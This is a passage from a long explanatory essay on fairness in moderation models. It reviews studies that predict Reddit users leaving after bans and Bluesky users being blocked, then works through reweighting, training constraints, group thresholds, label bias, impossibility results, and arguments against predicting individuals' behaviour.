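These labels record users' actions rather than moderators' decisions, but they have other faults. People count as leavers if they still read and vote but no longer comment, or if they return under a new name. The filters that Tessa and colleagues describe remove bots but not accounts that Reddit suspended, so some "leavers" may not have left voluntarily. If 10% of each of two groups leave voluntarily, and Reddit suspends 2% of the remaining users in one group and 8% in the other, 11.8% of the first group and 17.2% of the second will be labeled as leavers. Any bias in those suspensions would then be in the training data.

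*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) presents data on 25 sanctions, mostly against Reddit communities, with comments from the three months before and after each one. Its figures support the idea that communities react differently. After the 2020 ban, the number of r/ChapoTrapHouse users active elsewhere on Reddit fell by 6%, compared with 18% for r/The_Donald and 28% for r/GenderCritical. The largest fall, 48%, followed the 2018 ban of r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum about illegal online markets. Perhaps many people had a separate account for that subject and carried on with their main one.

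The labels also don't show that the ban made anyone leave, since some people leave Reddit in any seven-month period. On Wikipedia, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil compared blocked editors with similar unblocked ones. They found that blocked editors who left had been less active beforehand than those who stayed, but found no such difference among unblocked editors. This suggests that leaving during a block differs from ordinary departure. The Reddit study has no such comparison.

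### Who is in the data

The model's training data cover only people in communities that Reddit chose to ban. If, for example, Reddit banned left-wing forums only for threats but right-wing forums for insults as well, the left-wing users in the data would all come from extreme forums, and the model could misjudge members of milder ones. The 15 communities are also not a random sample of the banned ones. Ten are the largest, which were the only ones Reddit named. The other five come from a partly hidden list of the rest, which other researchers decoded before dropping private communities and those with fewer than 2,000 active users.

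About 194,000 people commented in the 15 communities in the seven months before the ban. The researchers kept only the 16,828 who commented in at least one of them every month. This excluded anyone who joined Reddit during those months, so the study can't show how well the model would work for newcomers. The researchers also dropped 288 people who had never commented outside the 15 communities. These people wrote nothing elsewhere after the ban, so they fit the definition of leavers. Including them would have raised the share who left from 14.9% to about 16%.

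Toxicity scores could introduce another bias, because the software that produces them can score harmless posts in some dialects too high. Suppose a platform has a majority group of 900 users and a minority group of 100. In each group, 20% of users are abusive, and 30% of abusive users leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. The software gives high scores to all the abusive users, but also to 20 of the 80 harmless users in the minority group. Overall, 28% of users with high scores leave, so a model that relied on these scores would give those 20 harmless users a 28% risk of leaving when their true risk is 10%. Training on real departures does not prevent this, because the minority group is too small to change the overall pattern much.

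In the actual model, the most useful feature by far was the trend in a person's comments outside the banned communities, but the average score for "identity attacks" (abuse aimed at a group) also ranked near the top. A developer could retrain the model without toxicity scores to see how much accuracy they add and whether the errors become more even.

### The missing audit

Tessa and colleagues recommend that future research audit platforms' moderation for fairness and explore fairness-aware learning. They did neither, though they rebalanced the numbers of leavers and stayers when training some of the models. Rebalancing helps a model detect a rare outcome, but it doesn't equalise errors between groups such as men and women.

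*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit for moderation software that uses only logged data, labels showing which decisions were correct, and a list of groups to compare. The audit looks for gaps between the groups at three stages of the process, not just in the final decisions. A similar audit of the Reddit model would not need access to the model's code, and the three stages could be the selection of users, the toxicity scores and the final predictions.

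At the first stage, reviewers who did not know which communities Reddit had banned could compare posts from banned communities with posts from similar ones that survived. At the second, they could check whether posts with the same toxicity score were equally abusive in each group. For the final predictions, the auditors would publish the share of each group that left, the false positive and false negative rates, and how many people left at each level of predicted risk. They would need several hundred leavers per group, because with 100, the share of leavers that the model correctly identifies is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. They should also check a sample of the people labeled as leavers to see whether any were suspended or switched to new accounts.

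Some groups are easy to define, such as members of a particular subreddit or people who joined recently. But Reddit users rarely state their race or gender, so auditors would have to ask them or guess. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that the way group labels go missing can change both the measured gaps and the remedy an audit recommends. Wrong guesses also distort the gaps. If there are equal numbers of men and women, with false positive rates of 10% and 20%, and software misidentifies a fifth of each group, the audit will report 12% and 18%.

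Cerulli and colleagues offer their dataset for studies of fairness, and its 15 bans of whole communities would let auditors check whether errors fall on the same kinds of users after each ban. But it covers only people who had posted at least ten messages in the banned community in the three months before the ban. It also replaces usernames with codes to protect privacy, which would make it hard to find out whether a particular user counted as leaving had been suspended by Reddit.

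*Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, a follow-up to the Reddit study, uses more sensitive information. Its 753 features include each person's age and gender as guessed by software. The paper does not report whether its estimates of overall changes in behaviour are equally accurate for men and women. When each of nine groups of features was used alone, the group that includes age and gender gave the second-largest average error. Guesses about gender might therefore be more useful for auditing the model than for making its predictions.

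### Going easier on likely leavers

Predictions like these could help a platform keep users who bring in revenue. Tessa and colleagues add that influential users who leave may take others with them. They studied bans of whole communities, but they expect similar models could eventually guide sanctions against individuals.

Suppose Reddit warned rule-breakers whom the model predicted would leave and suspended the rest. At the model's error rates for unseen communities, Reddit would only warn about 70 of every 100 rule-breakers from r/ChapoTrapHouse and 15 of every 100 from r/The_Donald, even though people from r/The_Donald were more than twice as likely to leave. The model's errors would determine which political side was treated more leniently.

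The policy would be unfair even if the predictions were perfect. The study found that more toxic users were more likely to leave, so Reddit would be lenient with many of the people who do the most harm, and the people they abuse would suffer for it. Loyal users would get the harsher sanction because they were willing to put up with it. The platform would gain most by reserving leniency for users with large audiences, whose abuse also reaches the most people.

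The best argument for leniency is that it may keep people who would go on to follow the rules. Among Wikipedia editors, 30% of those blocked for more than a day left within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found no significant difference in how often the two groups broke the rules again. If longer blocks cause people to leave without improving their behaviour, Wikipedia could shorten blocks for everyone without predicting who might leave.

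Being lenient only with likely leavers could also worsen everyone else's behaviour, if a sense of injustice leads people to reoffend. Editors who challenged their block directly were more likely to reoffend, while those who apologised, or whose block a moderator shortened, were less likely to. These are correlations, and people who apologise may differ in other ways. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil advise against using their models to assist moderation, because nobody has thoroughly tested them for bias.

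### Blocks on Bluesky

On Bluesky, anyone can see who has blocked whom. *Self-Moderation in the Decentralized Era*, by Bono, Liu and colleagues, uses data on nearly 2 million users' activity between June and August 2024. The data contain well over 100 million actions. Most are likes and posts, and 3.3 million are blocks. One account made more than 2% of the blocks, blocking about 74,000 others.

The researchers modelled 427,118 people who had written at least ten posts, mostly in English. They described each person with 86 features, including activity, position in the network, the toxicity of posts, and the political slant of the news sites the person linked to. No natural cut-off defines a "blocked user", so they tried many. About 90% of people had received fewer than ten blocks, and 0.6% had received more than 100.

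They measured performance with the AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen blocked user gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unblocked one. To calculate it, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as they lower the model's cut-off, then measure the area under the curve. The best results were 0.892 for the number of blocks and 0.875 for blocks per post.

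Most of the people such a model flags could still be false positives, as with the hypothetical hate speech filter at the start. Suppose "blocked" means in the top 1%, and a cut-off catches 80% of those users while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 allows. The model would flag about 88,000 people, and only 4% of them would be in the top 1%.

The model also doesn't forecast anything yet. Its features and the blocks come from the same three months, so some features may result from being blocked. For example, people who have blocked an account can no longer like its posts.

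Active users received far more blocks, and toxic users somewhat more. Bono and colleagues adjust for activity by dividing blocks by posts, but this does not adjust for audience size. If one reader in 1,000 blocks a post's author, a post with 1,000 readers leads to one block, and the same post with 100,000 readers leads to 100. The data include likes and follows, but not how many people saw each post.

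### The blocker's politics

A block is one user's decision, and it may depend more on that user than on the account blocked. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, tested this with accounts that posed as Democrats or Republicans. In December 2020 they randomly assigned 2,010 politically active Twitter users to receive a new follower from their own side or the other, and recorded who blocked it. Users were about 12 times as likely to block a follower from the other side as one from their own, a difference of almost 6 percentage points. In a second experiment in 2022, users blocked accounts from the other side about four times as often as politically neutral accounts.

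Democrats blocked opponents more than Republicans did, possibly because the Republican accounts had reposted material that was more toxic, more slanted and from less reliable sources. The researchers therefore surveyed 606 people using a profile with no posts. Participants were still about three times as likely to say they would block an opponent as a neutral account, with no significant difference found between the parties. This means politics alone can lead to a block, at least when people are imagining what they would do.

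When one political side outnumbers the other on a platform, accounts on the smaller side will receive more blocks for the same behaviour. For example, a platform's users might be 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans, with 6% of people blocking an opponent they come across and 0.5% blocking an ally. An account that 1,000 typical users see would then receive 16 blocks if it is Democratic and 49 if it is Republican. A model could predict these numbers accurately, but a platform that treated them as a measure of bad behaviour would punish Republicans for being outnumbered.

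Bono and colleagues found that features describing the political slant and reliability of shared links were among the least informative when used alone, and that leaving them out reduced accuracy only slightly. Politics may still have mattered, because a person's position in the network of likes and follows can also reveal their politics. They did not study why people block each other.

*Who's Blocking Whom?*, a follow-up that predicts whether one user will block another, offers further evidence that many blocks don't come from personal disputes. The blocker had recently followed the other person, or liked, reposted or replied to one of their posts, in only 5.2% of cases. Ranking accounts only by how many blocks they had recently received gave an AUROC of 0.736. The researchers warn that relying on this signal could reinforce unfair exclusion. In the example above, a tool might suggest blocking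 any account with more than 30 blocks. If 20 people followed the suggestion, the Republican account would have 69 blocks and the Democratic one would still have 16.

Bono and colleagues suggest their work could lead to systems that warn moderators about problematic users, and say any real system would need regular audits for bias. They did not report error rates for different political groups, and *Who's Blocking Whom?* does not list such a comparison among its four contributions. One useful test would be to count only blocks by people on the same political side as the account. In the example, 800 Democrats see the Democratic account and four block it, while 200 Republicans see the Republican account and one blocks it. The rate is 0.5% for both, which correctly reflects that the accounts behave alike. To do this on Bluesky, researchers would need to infer users' politics and find out how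 many people on each side saw the account.

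## Fairness methods applied to predictions about accounts

Fairness-aware learning, which Tessa and colleagues recommended but did not try, means adjusting a model's training or decisions to reduce differences between groups. Developers can reweight the data before training, add constraints to the training objective, or set a different decision threshold for each group after training. We can try each method on the invented platform from earlier, where 10% of users in each group break the rules but moderators sanctioned 216 of the 5,000 users in group A and 540 of the 5,000 in group B.

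### Reweighting the record

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight that removes the link between group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

Each example's weight is the share of examples that would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. In the paper's example, employers accept four out of five men and two out of five women. If sex made no difference, accepted women would be 30% of the ten applicants, but they are only 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. The one rejected man gets a weight of 2, each accepted man 0.75, and each rejected woman 0.67.

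The same formula gives these weights on the invented platform:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sanctioned | 216 | 1.75 | 378 |
| A, not sanctioned | 4,784 | 0.97 | 4,622 |
| B, sanctioned | 540 | 0.70 | 378 |
| B, not sanctioned | 4,460 | 1.04 | 4,622 |

With these weights, a model whose only input is group would predict 7.6% for everyone, instead of 4.3% for A and 10.8% for B. This is an improvement because the groups behave alike, but the platform can't learn that from its record. If people in B did break the rules two and a half times as often as people in A, the same weights would hide a real difference.

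Every sanction in B also gets the same weight. The 180 innocent people whom moderators sanctioned in B still count as 126 sanctions after weighting, twice the 63 for innocent people in A. If many of those 180 use the same slang, the model can still learn to treat it as a warning sign.

Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which changes labels instead of weights. A preliminary model ranks the users, and the developer relabels equal numbers from each group, starting with the most doubtful cases. Here the developer would clear 162 sanctioned people in B and mark 162 unsanctioned people in A as sanctioned. If the ranking could pick out innocent people, these changes would correct most of the moderators' mistakes in B. But the ranking comes from the same record. If it were no better than chance, 108 of the 162 people cleared in B would be violators, and about 151 of the 162 people marked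 in A would be innocent.

In experiments on census and crime data, Kamiran and Calders found that massaging reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But they measured accuracy on unaltered test data, so predictions that matched any discriminatory labels in that data counted as correct.

### Constraints during training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, change the goal of training instead. An ordinary model makes as few errors as possible. Theirs makes as few errors as possible within a limit such as this one:

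|P(Ŷ = 1 | group = g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε, for every group g

This is demographic parity with a small tolerance, ε. Equalised odds takes the same form, with separate limits for users labelled as violators and for everyone else. The method reaches the limit in steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Measure which group it flags too often.
3. Make it more costly to flag members of that group and less costly to flag others, then train again.
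4. Repeat until further changes to the costs make almost no difference.
5. Keep all the classifiers, and choose one at random for each decision.

Suppose a mistake normally carries a penalty of 1, and the method adds 0.2 to the penalty for flagging someone in B and subtracts 0.2 in A. If a person in B has probability q of a sanction, the average penalty is (1 − q) + 0.2 for flagging that person and q for not flagging them. The model will therefore flag people in B only when q is above 0.6, and people in A when q is above 0.4. The constraint works like a pair of separate cut-offs if the model has each user's group as an input. Otherwise, training has to narrow the gap by changing how much other features count, and the platform needs to know people's groups only during training.

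*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes a version of this method in the software toolkit AIF360. The tolerance limits how far each group's rate can be above or below the average, so the rates of two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance. A developer who wants flagging rates within two percentage points of each other should set the tolerance at one percentage point.

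Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighting, relabelling and group thresholds on data about income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. Nearly every method greatly reduced the gaps between groups with little effect on accuracy, though reweighting often left a substantial gap. None of these standard test datasets comes from an online platform, where the labels may be much worse.

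On the invented platform, a model could satisfy demographic parity by copying the moderators' decisions in A and ignoring a random 60% of the sanctions in B. A second model could satisfy it by copying all the sanctions in B and flagging 324 more people at random in A. Each model's predictions would differ from the record for about 324 people, so by the record the two are equally accurate and equally fair. But the first would spare 108 innocent people, whereas the second would wrongly flag about 302.

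### Thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model as it is and change how its scores become decisions. They calculate each group's true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off, find the pairs of rates that all groups can reach, and choose the pair whose mistakes do the least harm. Often no single cut-off gives a group the chosen pair. The system then uses two for that group, flags every account that scores above the higher one, and decides at random whether to flag those in between.

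Suppose careful reviewers have worked out who really broke the rules on the invented platform, so that the developers can correct a model that copies the moderators. If a missed violator and a wrongly flagged innocent person count as equally bad, the best equalised-odds correction gives these results:

| | Copies the moderators | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Violators caught in A | 180 | 184 |
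| Violators caught in B | 360 | 184 |
| Innocent people flagged in A | 36 | 92 |
| Innocent people flagged in B | 180 | 92 |

To achieve this, the platform would randomly ignore about half of the sanctions in B and randomly flag about 1.25% of the unsanctioned people in A. The error rates would be equal, but the platform would flag 56 more innocent people in A and catch far fewer violators overall. Matching only the false positive rates would avoid random flagging in A, but the platform would have to ignore four fifths of the sanctions in B and would catch only 14% of the violators there.

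Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds brings every group down to the accuracy of the group that is hardest to classify. They advise collecting better data and features first, and using their correction only when that is no longer possible. On the invented platform, this would mean reviewing A as often as B and finding out why moderators make more mistakes about people in B.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" reports a test using 301,536 US credit scores and a hypothetical lender. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their race, earned 92.8%. Full equalised odds earned 80.2%, and demographic parity earned 69.8%. The profit a lender gives up therefore depends a great deal on which fairness measure it chooses. These percentages would not apply to a platform, but the method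 could, because it needs only overall error rates for each group and no retraining.

### Fair by the record, unfair in fact

The corrections in the last table were possible only because reviewers had supplied the true labels. A platform that has only its moderation record would see no problem to correct:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned users whom the model flags | 100% | 100% |
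| Unsanctioned users whom the model flags | 0% | 0% |
| True violators whom the model flags | 36% | 72% |
| Innocent users whom the model flags | 0.8% | 4% |

The first two rows satisfy equalised odds exactly. A constraint or threshold set to achieve equalised odds on the record would therefore leave this model unchanged, despite the large gaps in the last two rows. Wikipedia's corrected model has a similar weakness, because its developers used the patrollers' pattern of reverts as the standard of fairness.

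Demographic parity does not use the labels, so it would at least reveal a gap here. But the first of the two models above, which ignores 60% of the sanctions in B, would still flag 1.6% of innocent people in B and 0.8% of those in A.

A small sample of carefully checked accounts would help more than a better algorithm. The threshold method needs only two rates for each group, which a platform could estimate roughly from a few hundred accounts without relabelling its whole record. For example, a random sample of 500 people from group A would include about 50 violators, so the platform would know the 36% only to within about 13 percentage points.

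### Labels missing for part of the population

Even perfectly accurate labels can be misleading if they cover only the people somebody chose to examine. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proved that a model adjusted to be fair on such data can still be unfair to people outside it, and that under certain conditions it harms the same group as before the adjustment.

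Suppose that 20% of innocent accounts in each group look suspicious, perhaps because they post many links. Moderators review only suspicious accounts in A but every account in B. The platform then sets a cut-off for each group that flags 10% of the innocent accounts that moderators reviewed. In A, all of those accounts look suspicious, so the cut-off flags 10% of the suspicious innocent accounts. In B, only a fifth of them do, so the cut-off has to flag half of the suspicious innocent accounts to reach 10%. When the platform applies these cut-offs to every account, it flags 2% of innocent accounts in A and 10% in B.

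Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in data on New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model on these stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it targeted the same share of innocent people, 11%, in every racial group. The rates were equal only among people the police had stopped. They estimated that, across the whole city, the model would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

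These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else in the model's other features. This is a strong assumption, because those features included the reasons for suspicion.

A developer who has data on the whole population can correct for unrepresentative labelled data by giving more weight to kinds of people who are rare in it but common outside it. Platforms are better placed to do this than the police, because they hold data on accounts that nobody reviewed. But weighting can't help with kinds of accounts that moderators never review, such as the ordinary-looking ones in A, and it can't correct wrong labels.

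### Why the measures conflict

So far both groups have had the same base rate. When base rates differ, fairness measures conflict even if the labels are correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) expresses this conflict in one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, m the share of the group's violators that the model misses, and v the model's precision, which is the share of the group's flagged accounts that broke the rules.

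Among N accounts, the model catches N × p × (1 − m) violators. For each violator it catches, it also flags (1 − v)/v innocent people. There are N × (1 − p) innocent people altogether, so:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose a model has 80% precision and misses 30% of violators in each of two groups of 10,000 accounts. In a group with a 10% base rate, it catches 700 violators and wrongly flags 175 of the 9,000 innocent accounts, or 1.9%. In a group with a 20% base rate, it catches 1,400 violators and wrongly flags 350 of the 8,000 innocent accounts, or 4.4%. A flagged account is equally likely to be a violator in either group, but an innocent account is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group.

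The platform could lower the second group's false positive rate to 1.9% and keep precision at 80%, but the model would then miss 69% of that group's violators. It could instead flag more innocent people in the first group until the false positive rates matched at 4.4%. Precision for the first group would then fall to 64%, so moderators could no longer treat flags as equally reliable for both groups.

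Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In data on 6,150 defendants in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. High-risk labels were about equally precise for both groups. But among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and current charge.

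*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a similar result for scores. Suppose that innocent people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that violators have the same average score, y. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of violators in each group. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

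(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p(1 + x − y)

Both groups have the same x and y, but p differs between them. The equation can hold for two different values of p only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means every innocent person scores 0 and every violator scores 1. Calibration and equal average scores are therefore compatible only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

The true base rates on the invented platform are equal, so its developers do not have to make this choice. They would think they had to, because the sanction rates in the record are 4.3% and 10.8%. Chouldechova warns of the same problem in criminal justice. US police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so if they catch offenders in one group more often, the measured base rates will be wrong.

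When a score can't be calibrated and also have equal false positive rates across groups, the choice between them should depend on how the platform uses the score. If the platform uses it to suspend people, unequal false positive rates matter most, because each false positive suspends an innocent person. If the score only decides which accounts a moderator looks at first, the case for calibration is stronger, because it lets moderators find violations with the least reading.

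### When the platform does not know people's groups

Most platforms don't know their users' race, religion or politics. Hardt and colleagues' thresholds require this information for every decision. Reweighting and the training constraints need it only for the training examples, but Agarwal and colleagues left training without it as an open problem.

A platform can guess which group a person belongs to. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies group thresholds when some of these guesses are wrong. On the invented platform, 90% of B and 10% of A write in a particular language. Suppose the platform assumes that everyone who writes in it belongs to B, and ignores four fifths of their sanctions. The false positive rate would fall from 4% to 1.1% in B and from 0.8% to 0.7% in A, which would remove most of the gap. But the rate would stay at 4% for people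 in B who write in another language.

Models can also infer a person's group without being designed to. A graph model scores each account partly from the accounts connected to it. Suppose everyone on the invented platform has 200 contacts, 80% of them in their own group. On average, moderators will have sanctioned about 11 contacts of a person in A and 19 contacts of a person in B. A model could guess the person's group correctly about 85% of the time from that number alone. An innocent person in B could get a higher score because moderators had sanctioned the person's contacts, some of them wrongly.

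The training constraints can be applied to a graph model, since they work with any classifier that can weigh some mistakes more heavily than others. However, their mathematical guarantee depends on accounts being independent examples. In a graph, one wrongful suspension can affect many people's scores, so a developer should test the model on whole communities left out of its training data.

Using group membership in the decision itself may also be illegal. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had more accidents. The ruling concerned insurance, but it shows why a company may prefer a method that uses group data only in training.

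Collecting that data raises a separate legal problem, which the EU has eased. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the legal basis for using sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias. The European Commission's proposal for these amendments, in a document published by the Council of the European Union, covered companies that provide or use any AI system. The National Law Review reports that data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards.

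ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this AI Act provision, which allows companies to use sensitive data deliberately to correct bias, from a proposed change to the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The proposed change concerns sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

A platform that is legally allowed to use the data still has to collect it. It could ask a random sample of users, store their answers separately from the moderation system, and use them only to train and audit models. Some users would refuse, especially those who distrust the platform, so the sample might miss the users whom moderators had treated worst.

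### Small groups

Suppose a platform checks 200 innocent accounts from a small language community and finds that its model wrongly flagged eight of them, or 4%. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 7%. To reduce the margin to one point, the platform would need to check nearly 1,500 accounts. Estimates of missed violations are even less precise, because violators are rarer. With 20 known violators and a detection rate of 70%, the margin is about 20 points.

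Small groups also weaken the guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues give for their training method. The possible gap on new data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples in a group, so a group with a quarter as many examples has about twice the possible gap. For equalised odds, the gap depends on the separate numbers of violators and non-violators in each group. Dividing people by both race and gender makes every group smaller still.

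A platform can sample more accounts from small groups, combine several months of data, or merge similar groups. But a merged figure may hide worse treatment of one of the groups, as Meta's average error rates could.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models with the same error rates may still make different mistakes. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and some of the model's starting values. They kept the 35 versions that were close in accuracy to a published model. At least one version disagreed with the others on 34% of the test texts.

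That figure overstates the effect of any one change of model, because it counts a text even if only one of the 35 versions differed from the rest. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts. The researchers also chose datasets that are hard to classify, and in one of them the published model classified only 58% of texts correctly. But versions disagreed even on some texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously. Conflicting decisions were also more common for anti-LGBTQ texts (35%) than for texts attacking women or men (about 30%).

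The study tested posts, not accounts. Some of this randomness will average out over hundreds of posts if a platform judges an account by its share of flagged posts. It may not average out if a model gives each account a single score, so a person could lose an account because of the random seed used to train the model. An appeal would be unlikely to reveal this, because the disagreement between models becomes visible only when somebody trains a second one.

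Several models could vote, and a person could decide the cases where they disagree. Gomez and colleagues also cite research that presents disagreement as an opportunity for developers to choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. Developers need reliable labels to make that choice, because two models can look equally fair when judged by the moderation record even if one is much worse for innocent people.

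The training constraints and group thresholds add their own randomness. This can equalise the rates for groups, but two people who behaved identically may get different decisions. Random selection is easier to defend for choosing which accounts to review again than for choosing which to remove.

### Predictions that change behaviour

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Prediction, performativity, and potential outcomes* gives two examples. A seemingly accurate prediction that someone is at high risk of unemployment can be self-fulfilling. A seemingly accurate prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can be self-defeating if it leads staff to treat the patient less urgently.

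A platform's predictions could be self-fulfilling, as in the feedback loop described earlier, or they could lead to warnings that prevent the predicted violations. Suppose 300 of 1,000 accounts would break a rule, but a warning persuades half of those users to stop. The next record will show a 15% violation rate. A model trained on that record might rate similar accounts as safe. The platform would then stop warning them, and violations would rise again.

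One response is to train the model to predict what will happen after the platform acts on the prediction, but the same paper warns that this often has undesirable results. On a platform, the model might become very accurate at predicting sanctions that its own scores caused. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a blog post about the working paper of almost the same name, also warns against fixating on predictive accuracy when models inform decisions about people.

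A platform could instead estimate the effect of acting by warning a random half of the accounts with similar scores and comparing their later behaviour with the other half's. If it did this separately in each group, it could also learn whether warnings worked equally well for both. The experiment would leave some likely violators without a warning for a while, so it would suit spam better than threats.

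### Should platforms predict individuals at all?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that better fairness methods will not solve these problems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them. In their view, such systems share recurring flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised benefits, so any such system should be considered illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. In the 2024 version, for which they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, they go further and say that these concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

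This argument applies to only some moderation software. A classifier that detects a threat in a post judges something the user has already written. A model that uses someone's contacts and past sanctions to predict that they will make a threat next month falls under the definition. If the platform suspends the account, it punishes a person who might never have made the threat, and the suspension prevents anyone from finding out whether they would have.

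The best argument against banning scores is that human judgement may be worse. Chouldechova points to a large body of research in which data-driven risk tools tended to be more accurate than professionals, and argues that "negative headlines" are not a good reason to abandon them. Banning scores would not stop moderators from forming expectations about users. On the invented platform, moderators treated B worse without using a model. A model's scores are also easier to test than a moderator's hunches, because an auditor can change one feature of an account and run the model again.

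However, that research concerned psychology and criminal justice. A tool also has to learn from good labels to be better than the people it replaces. Even if a model learned from carefully checked accounts and was more accurate than moderators, that would not justify punishing people for what they might do.

The harm also depends on what follows from a prediction. Chouldechova shows that, when a high score brings a fixed penalty, the gap between innocent people in two groups is:

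gap in average penalty = extra penalty for a high score × gap in false positive rates

A model that copies the invented platform's record has a false positive rate 3.2 percentage points higher for B than for A. If every flag led to a 30-day suspension, innocent people in B would lose almost a day more on average than those in A. If every flag led to a one-day limit on posting, the difference would be about 46 minutes. If moderators used the score only to choose which accounts to review, it would impose no penalty by itself, but unequal review could still lead to unequal sanctions.
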